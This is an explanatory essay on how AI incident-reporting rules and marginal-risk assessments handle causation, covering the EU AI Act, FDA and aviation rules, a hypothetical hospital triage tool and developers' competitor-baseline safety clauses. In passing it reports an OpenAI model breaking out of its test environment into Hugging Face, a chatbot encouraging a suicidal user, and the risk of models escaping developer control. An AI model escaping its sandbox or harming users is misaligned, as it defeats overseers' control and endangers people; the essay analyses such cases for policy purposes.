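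The 15-day outer limit is hard to apply when the cause is in doubt. An injury is a serious incident only if the AI system led to it, so a provider could argue that it was not aware of one until it had finished investigating. That reading would make the limit pointless, so it is more sensible to start the 15 days when the provider knows about the injury and has some reason to connect it with the system.

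The draft guidance repeats the deadlines but doesn't settle when they start. The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has one box for the date someone detected the incident and another for the date the company became aware that it was reportable. The general-purpose code is clearer, because its deadlines run from when the company learns of its model's involvement.

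Article 73 also protects evidence by requiring a provider to tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft gives software updates and overwritten logs as examples. The requirement could also help an injured patient whose expert wants to rerun the system.

### Is the guidance final, and does the duty apply yet?

The AI Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on serious AI incidents by 2 August 2025. The Commission announced a draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It still listed the guidance as in preparation late that year and does not appear to have published a final version since.

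The Commission originally expected the duty to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), less than a week before the old deadline.

Holistic AI's *Article 113* lists the new dates. The rules that define high-risk systems and set out most of the duties attached to them now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Article 73 was not postponed, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk do not apply yet, so in practice the Article 73 duty probably begins on the later dates.

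The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, which is why OpenAI already had somewhere to report the Hugging Face break-in.

### Older rules that ask for less proof

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has collected reports about medical devices for decades, requires a manufacturer to report when it has information reasonably suggesting that a device "may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury. A device meets the FDA's definition if it may have been a factor, including through user error. A nurse's misreading of the triage tool's screen could therefore require a report in the United States, while the Commission's draft might exclude it.

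Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. They need not report an injury if a medically qualified person could reasonably conclude that the device played no part in it. So the device counts as a possible factor unless someone has a good reason to rule it out.

Air accident rules separate the decision to investigate from the question of cause. An investigation begins when someone has died or been seriously injured in connection with a flight, or when the aircraft has serious damage. Investigators then list the contributing factors, which the UN's aviation agency defines as anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. This is looser than the but-for test, because the accident might still have happened without the factor.

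In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Automated flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the software's reliance on a single sensor, a miscalibrated replacement sensor, and incomplete notes about problems on the previous flight. The list was chronological, and the investigators stated that the order did not show how much each factor had contributed. Airlines and regulators could act on all nine without agreeing on which mattered most.

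The US crash-reporting order for automated driving, which the road safety regulator NHTSA issued in 2021, avoids the question of causation in another way. A manufacturer must report a sufficiently serious crash if the automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The manufacturer does not have to decide whether the software or the driver was to blame. A crash still counts if the driver took control two seconds before hitting a wall.

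This kind of trigger suits cars because a crash happens at a definite moment and the system was usually doing something relevant just before. It would not suit chatbots. If 3 in every 1,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died each year, a rate assumed only for illustration, OpenAI would have to report about 46,000 deaths a week, most of which it would have no way of knowing about.

### The hospital's 16 patients under each rule

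To compare the triggers, suppose they all cover the triage tool and the hospital has only its overall figures, 16 misses in every 100 patients with the tool and 10 before it. Suppose also that 20 of the 84 patients the tool catches still suffer serious harm because they are so ill.

| Trigger | Reports for every 100 patients |
|---|---|
| California and New York | 0 |
| Draft EU guidance, if harm must be "more probable" and the baseline is the old procedure | 0 |
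| Draft EU guidance, if the baseline is the same tool without a fault | 16 |
| EU general-purpose code, if 37.5% is a "reasonable likelihood" | 16, which the developer could combine |
| OECD definition | 1 incident covering the whole series |
| US medical device rules | 16 |
| A rule like NHTSA's, based on use shortly before the harm | 36 |

The California and New York laws produce nothing because the tool did none of the things they list, however many patients it harmed.

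Under the draft EU guidance, whether an injury qualifies again depends on the baseline. No injury qualifies if the tool is compared with the old procedure. But the draft's comparison is with a fault-free version of the tool, which misses only 4 patients, and against that baseline every injury qualifies. A provider wouldn't know this until it found the fault, and it might not look very hard if it thought it had no injuries to report.

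The OECD definition fits the hospital case best because it allows a series of events to count as a single incident. If the figures show that the tool harmed six patients, nobody has to identify which six.

The tool would probably count as a medical device in Europe. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of such devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights, for instance if the tool mostly missed patients from one ethnic group. The draft would limit even that to serious interference on a large scale. Injuries fall under the EU's medical device law, which has a lower reporting threshold than the AI Act because it covers incidents that "might have led" to serious harm. Manufacturers must also report a significant rise in the number of certain less serious incidents, so the device law already covers some problems that appear in a group's figures but not in any single case.

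### What a strict trigger misses

On the strictest reading, the regulator receives no report about a tool that harms 6 patients in every 100. Overdetermined harm also goes unreported. On the ward with too few nurses, a faulty procedure and an AI system that misses alerts, any two of these failures are enough to injure a patient. When all three occur, the missed alert is not a but-for cause, so the provider files no report. If the hospital then hires more nurses, the other two failures remain and the next patient is injured too. An early report about the alerts might have prevented that injury.

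The problem with a loose trigger like NHTSA's is that 30 of the 36 reports concern patients whom the tool did not harm, and nothing in an individual report distinguishes them from the other six. The reports become useful only when someone compares their number with the 30 patients who would have come to harm under the old procedure. For that comparison, a regulator needs to know how many patients the tool assessed and how patients fared before it was introduced, as well as who was injured.

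### Evidence of too few reports

Most reporting systems miss many incidents. In 1986, before American hospitals were legally required to report device problems, the US General Accounting Office found that fewer than 1% of these problems were reported to the FDA. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' internal reporting systems had captured about 14% of the events that harmed patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. Staff had not considered 62% of all the harmful events reportable.

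That second figure suggests that the wording of a reporting trigger matters. Nurses may not report an injury they see as part of the illness, which is an easy mistake when an AI system has worsened an existing condition. But wording cannot explain every missed report, because in another quarter of cases the staff usually reported such events but had not reported this one.

Even a simple reporting trigger depends on the company finding out what happened. In about the first ten months of NHTSA's order, Tesla reported 273 of the 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems. NHTSA warned against using the figures to compare manufacturers, partly because some companies receive crash data automatically from their cars while others may have to wait for a customer to complain. In 2025 the agency opened an audit of Tesla because many of its reports had arrived months after the crashes. A company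 may also know what happened and leave it out of its report, as Cruise did with the dragging.

### Evidence of too many

The FDA now receives more than two million device reports a year. Many of them may be useful, so the number alone does not show over-reporting, but no agency can investigate them all.

Drug trials provide better evidence because they use a trigger much like the AI Act's "reasonable likelihood". UK government guidance, *Clinical trials for medicines*, defines an adverse reaction as one with a "reasonable possibility" of a causal relationship, meaning that facts or arguments suggest one. American rules use a similar test for urgent safety reports. In 2016, Jarow and colleagues at the FDA published a review of 160 randomly chosen urgent reports from cancer trials and found that only 22 were informative.

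Cancer patients often become very ill whether or not a drug harms them, so a single bad outcome reveals little about the drug. Under American rules, companies must therefore compare the treatment group with patients who did not get the drug when the disease commonly causes the same harm, and report the harm if it is more common in the treatment group. The triage tool has the same problem, and the same solution would work. One report that misses had risen from 10 to 16 in every 100 would be more useful than 16 separate reports.

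Fear of punishment can also produce needless reports. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office received about 500 calls a week about data breaches. It said that in roughly a third of these calls, the caller decided after talking to staff that the breach did not meet the reporting threshold. A phone call seems an easy way to filter out such cases, but it works less well when nobody yet knows what caused the harm.

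### A short notice first, and the cause later

Arnold and Llerena argue that basic reports should have a much lower threshold than the state laws set. They would consider whether an event was unexpected, revealed a dangerous capability or exposed a security failure, even if it hurt nobody. If a full report would interfere with the emergency response, they suggest a simple notice first and a thorough report after the event is over or when officials ask for it.

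Under the EU code, a company's first report must cover the harm, the chain of events and the model's involvement. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Only the final report has to include the full root cause analysis. California requires the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer could meet those requirements without explaining what else had gone wrong.

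The main objection is that a low reporting threshold would send regulators too many notices about harm that AI systems did not cause. The drug trial figures show that this is a real danger, but combining reports can avoid some of it. The code lets a company add similar incidents to its first report, and Arnold and Llerena propose regular summaries of anonymous reports, which would suit the triage tool well. A sudden break-in still needs its own notice, but break-ins are far less common.

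A second objection is that companies may never properly revise their first account. Early accounts are often wrong, and a company that blamed a user on the third day may be reluctant to blame its own software on the sixtieth. A first notice should therefore focus on what happened, including any harm the company thinks somebody else caused. A complete account of the Cruise crash would have mentioned the dragging, whatever Cruise believed about the first collision.

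### Recording the AI's role and the older failure

A report that names only the AI system can be as misleading as one that names only the user. In a 2024 review, Handley and colleagues read 429 FDA reports about devices that use AI. They judged that 108 were potentially related to the AI and that 148 lacked enough information to tell. A count of injuries to which AI had contributed would have had to leave out about a third of the reports.

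On the Commission's draft form, the provider would describe the "likely causality" and, in the final report, possible root causes and "causative factors". A careful provider could mention an unsafe procedure or an ill patient there, but this form also does not prompt for either. The EU code calls for the factors that contributed to the model's outputs, which is a narrower category than the factors that contributed to the harm.

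OpenAI could help fill this gap by answering some of Arnold and Llerena's questions. They ask how hard it was to escape from the test environment and whether OpenAI had secured it properly. If the environment was weak, the break-in would be less impressive evidence of the models' abilities, but it would raise more concern about OpenAI's precautions. They also ask what instructions and incentives the models had, because an agent under strong pressure to finish a test may behave differently elsewhere.

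A form could ask for this directly. For one of the triage tool's patients, the entries might look like this:

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What did the AI system do? | It ranked the patient last |
| What was already going wrong? | The old procedure missed 10 of every 100 such patients |
| What did the AI system change? | Unknown for this patient; 6 more misses in every 100 overall |
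| What is the evidence? | Ward records from before and after the change, but no trial |

"Unknown" has to be an acceptable answer to the third question. Otherwise people will guess, and their guesses will appear in official statistics as findings.

The strongest objection is that companies would use the second question to shift blame. A chatbot developer could fill the box with a dead user's medical history, much as OpenAI emphasised Adam's years of suicidal thoughts in its answer in *Raine*. That history is relevant but private, and it does not show that the chatbot made no difference. Asking for evidence of what the AI system changed would make this tactic less effective, because a user's long illness is not evidence of that.

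The provider may also know little about the older failure. In the hospital example, only the hospital has the figures for the old procedure, and it may not want to share them. It would be better for the hospital to complete that part of the form. The draft guidance requires a deployer to inform the provider within 24 hours of identifying a serious incident, so the two would already be in contact. Fernández Ashman and colleagues also want users, researchers and whistleblowers to be able to report incidents. Their accounts could correct a company's version of events, although there would be more reports to read.

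### Protecting reports from lawsuits

Companies have a reason to be vague about causation on incident report forms. If the triage tool's developer writes that a fault contributed to 16 injuries, the patients' lawyers will want to use that sentence in court.

To reassure providers, the Commission's draft form states that a report is not a conclusion that the AI system "caused or contributed to" the incident. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates a separate form for general-purpose models to 4 November 2025. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that filing this separate form is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

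Such a statement is weak protection because it governs how a court interprets the report but does not keep the report out of court. A claimant could still use the report to show that the company knew about earlier injuries. The FDA gives manufacturers a similar assurance. Congress gave hospitals stronger protection by generally barring private parties from using a hospital's device report as evidence in a lawsuit, unless whoever made the report knew it was false.

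California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymized annual summary of them. This confidentiality may make developers more candid, but outside researchers cannot check whether a developer has described the AI's role honestly.

The objection to stronger protection is that injured people need the evidence. The hospital's patients already struggle to prove causation, and the developer's investigation may be the best analysis anyone does. A company could also put every damaging fact into a protected report and then argue that the facts themselves were protected.

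In lawsuits over air accidents, American law bars the National Transportation Safety Board's own reports, including its conclusions about the cause, but admits its investigators' factual reports. A similar compromise for AI would protect the provider's opinion about why the tool missed a patient, while leaving the logs, the software version and the sequence of events available to the patient's lawyers.

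Facts and opinions are harder to separate when an incident involves a chatbot. When a company describes the events that led to a user's death, it has to choose which of several thousand messages to include, and that choice already depends on what it thinks mattered. The family would need the whole transcript to see what the company left out.

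## How risk assessments count harm that might happen anyway

Lawsuits and incident reports deal with harm that has already happened. A risk assessment applies the but-for test to the future, by comparing the harm we should expect with an AI system and the harm we should expect without it. The difference is the system's marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the system − expected harm without it

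Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. For the hospital's triage tool, the marginal risk is the 6 extra missed patients per 100. A patient deciding whether to trust the ward needs the absolute risk, which is all 16 missed patients per 100.

### The debate over open models

The idea became prominent in AI policy through a dispute over open models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. Critics feared that criminals would use such models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that risk assessments should measure how much risk an open model adds beyond that of existing technology. Publishing a model adds little risk if criminals can find the same help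 with a search engine.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists six steps for assessing the risk that open models add. An assessor describes the threat, the risk that exists without open models, and the existing defences. She then gives evidence of the added risk, considers how hard it would be to defend against, and states her assumptions. For scam emails, she would find out how many people already fall for emails written by humans, and how many emails spam filters stop, before estimating what a model adds.

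For several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to establish the marginal risk. They also thought researchers often disagreed because they had studied different steps under different assumptions.

Companies now assess the marginal risk of closed models too. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, describe several baselines that companies use, including a human doing the same task, models from an earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. They consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, partly because the absolute probability of a rare catastrophe is hard to estimate, but they object to using a competitor's model as the baseline.

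### Measuring what AI adds

An uplift study is an experiment that measures the difference AI makes. Researchers give two groups of people the same tasks, but only one group has access to AI.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four task sets with an expert comparison, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than novices did using them, so the novices were not using the models to their full ability.

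*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) found a much smaller effect in a real laboratory. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups for eight weeks of practical work. Both groups could use ordinary websites, and one could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the central series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, but their data were also consistent with anything from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling.

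Answering questions about laboratory work is presumably easier than doing it. But the trial tested models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so its results are weak evidence about the models of December 2026.

Neither study measures marginal risk directly, because that also depends on how many people would attempt something harmful and what else would stop them. The laboratory trial's comparison is still useful because it measured the combined effect of three companies' models, which participants could switch between. If the researchers had removed only one company's model, participants could have used the other two, and the difference might have been close to zero.

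### Two developers who each add nothing

Suppose the yearly chance of some disaster is 1% if nobody releases a capable model and 3% if either of two developers, Alder and Birch, releases one. The chance is still 3% if both release, because an attacker needs only one model.

The first developer to release its model raises the chance by 2 percentage points, and the second adds nothing. Once both models are available, Alder and Birch can each truthfully say that withdrawing only their own model would leave the chance at 3%, so each model has a marginal risk of zero. Together the models still add 2 points, because withdrawing both would lower the chance to 1%.

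This is the same problem as the two merging fires, but with the probability of harm instead of actual harm. The Shapley value would assign one point to each developer, but Alder could not use that figure to work out what withdrawing would achieve.

Zero is the right answer if Alder wants to know what it can change alone. If Birch has published its weights, nobody can recall every copy, and Alder can reasonably treat the 3% as fixed. If both companies run their models on their own servers, both could still withdraw them, so a regulator with power over both companies should compare a world with both models to a world with neither.

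The same thing can go wrong before anyone releases a model. Suppose each developer has promised not to add more than 0.5 points, and each thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will release. Alder calculates its expected contribution:

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points

That is within its limit, so Alder releases. Birch makes the same calculation and releases too. Each expected to add 0.4 points, but together they have added 2. Their forecasts about each other were accurate, which is partly why both felt free to go ahead.

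### The creeping baseline

Risk can also build up unnoticed when developers compare each model with the one before it. If a new model may add at most 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of disaster, and every release adds 0.4, then every release passes while the total risk keeps rising.

| Release | Yearly chance afterwards | Added since the previous release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
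| None | 1.0% | – | – |
| 1st | 1.4% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| 2nd | 1.8% | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 5th | 3.0% | 0.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 10th | 5.0% | 0.4 points | 4.0 points |

All ten releases pass, even though the chance of disaster has risen from 1% to 5%. The second release would have failed if the assessment had used the original 1% as its baseline.

A fixed baseline, however, would block the second developer even though the first developer's model poses most of the same risk. It also becomes harder to estimate each year. By 2030, nobody will have good evidence of what the world would have been like with only the models of 2023, because defenders will have changed their methods too. A limit on the total risk from all developers would be better than either baseline, but no single company can enforce one.

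### What the companies' policies allow

The leading developers publish safety frameworks, policies that set out which severe risks they test for and which safeguards they will apply. Under these policies, developers mostly decide whether a model is dangerous by comparing it with a fixed baseline. For biological risks, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and the baseline for one of Anthropic's thresholds is a world with only the best models of 2023. The baseline for Google's misuse thresholds is a world without generative AI. Companies consider competitors' models when they decide how strong their safeguards need to be.

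OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) allows the company to lower its own requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The change must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", OpenAI must announce it, and OpenAI's safeguards must stay "more protective than the other AI developer".

A less noticeable passage, which may matter more, lists "the baseline risk from other deployments" among the factors OpenAI's internal safety group weighs when it judges whether the safeguards for any dangerous model are sufficient. The three conditions do not apply to that judgement.

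On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework to Astra, the first model the company placed in its highest risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement since.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. By May 2025, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". A rewrite in February 2026 separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

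The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, sets special procedures for cases where Anthropic finds that the industry's absolute risk is high but goes ahead partly on the marginal-risk argument that its own contribution is small. In its published risk report, Anthropic must then compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how far the comparison affected the decision, and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument "plays a major role", the board and an independent trust that helps choose the board must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even where its own share is limited.

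However, if Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained the risk, the policy commits the company to delaying its own work as needed to meet a high standard. Both commitments require clear or strong evidence about other companies, which Anthropic admits it will often lack.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated on 17 April, has the simplest clause. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google lists this among the factors it considers in deciding whether the remaining misuse risk is acceptable. The clause does not require an announcement or special approval. Google omits the comparison from the corresponding list for models that could automate AI research, perhaps because a second such model can be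 dangerous whatever the first one does.

Williams and colleagues read the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models as allowing a company to consider open models when deciding how well to protect its own model's weights from theft. That makes sense, because thieves gain little by stealing a model weaker than one they can download for free. Williams and colleagues find it unclear whether the code also lets a company use a competitor's model to justify weaker safeguards against other dangers.

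The code relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than another. One such duty is publishing summaries of the company's safety documents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. This exception requires a safe model for comparison, while the companies' clauses apply when a competitor's model is unsafe.

### The case for looking at competitors

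The simplest argument for these clauses is that a safeguard can be expensive and prevent no harm. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system uses about 20% extra computing power. If attackers can get identical help from an open model, the money spent on monitoring might prevent more harm elsewhere.

Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research on the most capable models. It wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. The argument is reasonable, though any developer that considers itself more careful than the others can use it, and most probably do.

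A company under commercial pressure might lower its safeguards even without a written clause, but OpenAI's clause at least requires it to announce the change and give reasons.

### The case against

Williams and colleagues point out that before relying on such a clause, a company has to establish that the other model is as dangerous as its own, that the other model's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not raise the total risk.

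Companies struggle to establish what even their own models can do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections without knowing whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Companies can easily misjudge competitors' models too, since they can study them only from outside. Competitors also keep some safeguards secret, so their models may look less protected than they are.

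The two-developer example assumes that attackers treat the models as interchangeable. Williams and colleagues doubt this, because an attacker may not know about the more dangerous model or may find it hard to run. Suppose one attacker in ten would only ever use Birch's model. Alder's release then raises the chance of disaster from 1% to 2.8%, and Birch's raises it to 3%, adding 0.2 percentage points rather than nothing. Attackers might also combine two models with different strengths, which could raise the chance above 3%.

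The argument mostly fails for accidents. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal user, the existence of a worse chatbot matters only if he would otherwise have used it. The companies' clauses cover only the most severe risks, such as weapons and major cyberattacks, so this is not an objection to them as written, but it is a reason not to extend them to ordinary chatbot safety.

This objection applies directly where a model might escape its developer's control. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%, almost double. OpenAI's clause covers AI self-improvement, one of the areas where a model could escape, and makes no exception for that area.

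Even accurate assessments could lower standards across the industry. Suppose the least careful developer blocks 40% of dangerous requests and three others block 95%. Under OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay more protective, each of the three could cut its rate to 41%. If a newcomer then blocked only 10%, they could drop to 11%. Only the condition about overall risk, which is the hardest to check, would stop them.

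European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, according to Williams and colleagues. The AI clauses are less strict because they use the weakest competitor as the reference point. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because another airline had killed more people.

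The argument that the harm would have happened anyway could fail in court. In one example, a miner works at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause his cancer. Each company could argue that its own failure to protect him made no difference because the other four exposures were enough, but some courts would hold all five liable. The American rule gives the same result when three people lean on a parked car and any two of them would have been enough to move it. A developer that weakened its safeguards because a competitor had none might therefore have a marginal risk of zero and still be a factual cause of the harm.

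The company would have a better defence on fault, since it is hard to call someone careless for dropping a precaution that would have prevented nothing. But a company that introduced a safeguard and later removed it can't easily claim that it couldn't have foreseen the danger, and its public announcement of the change would be evidence of what it knew.

### Risk that depends on an existing weakness

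The marginal risk of an AI system also depends on where people use it. Suppose a system doubles the rate at which some procedure fails. Where 1% of cases failed before, 2% now fail, an increase of 1 percentage point. Where 10% failed before, 20% now fail, an increase of 10 points. In general, if b is the old failure rate and the system multiplies it by k, the system adds:

(k − 1) × b

The software is identical in both places, but its marginal risk is ten times as high in the second. A ratio from an uplift study has the same limitation. Making people 4.16 times as accurate would raise a score of 5% to about 21% and a score of 20% to about 83%.

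A trial in one place can mislead people elsewhere. Suppose a well-run hospital tests an AI system and finds that failures rise from 1% to 2% of cases. At least three explanations fit that result, and they lead to very different predictions for a hospital where 10% of cases already fail.

| How the system affects failures | Well-run hospital | Weaker hospital |
|---|---|---|
| It doubles the existing rate | 1% to 2% | 10% to 20% |
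| It adds one failure in every 100 cases | 1% to 2% | 10% to 11% |
| It replaces the old procedure and fails in 2% of cases | 1% to 2% | 10% to 2% |

In the weaker hospital, the system could add 10 points, add 1 point or remove 8. The trial result alone does not show which, so assessors have to test the system in a weak hospital too, or find out how it causes the extra failures. A system that distracts nurses might do the most damage where there are too few of them, while one that takes over a task might help most where staff do that task badly.

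An assessor should therefore examine the system together with the place that will use it. This is difficult for the developer of a general-purpose model, who cannot visit every hospital. Companies that sign the EU code accept in its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) that they should consider foreseeable surroundings, such as software that someone may build the model into. Microsoft's framework of February 2025, which Williams and colleagues excerpt, goes further by including "societal and institutional factors", which would include a short-staffed ward. The hospital knows its own staffing and failure rate, so it is better able than the developer to finish the assessment.

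### Repair the weakness or restrict the AI?

When an AI system makes an existing weakness worse, removing the system and repairing the weakness both reduce the harm. Suppose the system doubles the failure rate at the hospital where 10% of cases failed before it arrived, raising the rate to 20%. Removing the system brings the rate back to 10%. Repairing the procedure so that only 1% of cases would fail without the system brings the rate to 2% with the system still in use. Doing both brings it to 1%.

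Here the repair prevents far more harm than the restriction, even though the AI system caused half the failures. But if the hospital could only cut its procedure's failure rate from 10% to 6%, the rate with the system would be 12%, and removing the system would be better. For a system that multiplies failures by k, repair is better only if it cuts the old rate to less than 1/k of what it was, which here means below 5%.

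Repair has another advantage when several developers offer similar models. Withdrawing only Alder's model leaves the chance of disaster at 3%, because attackers can still use Birch's. Repairing the software flaws that attackers exploit protects against attacks using either model, and it requires no agreement between the two developers. If repair halved the chance of disaster, the chance would fall to 1.5%. Restricting both models would lower it further, to 1%, but someone would have to make both companies comply.

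OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes a similar case for cybersecurity. The company wants defenders to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have wide access to powerful AI tools, and it mentions decades of insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. The argument clearly serves OpenAI's interests, since other organisations would do much of the repair work. It is still a good argument for fixing old software flaws, because the fixes also protect against attackers who use no AI or use a model that nobody can withdraw.

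The argument is much less convincing when the weakness is a person's illness. Nobody can cure every depressed teenager before the next chatbot release, but within days a developer can change how its chatbot answers them. Staff shortages fall in between. A hospital could switch off a harmful triage tool immediately, spend a year hiring nurses, and then test the tool again on the better-staffed ward.
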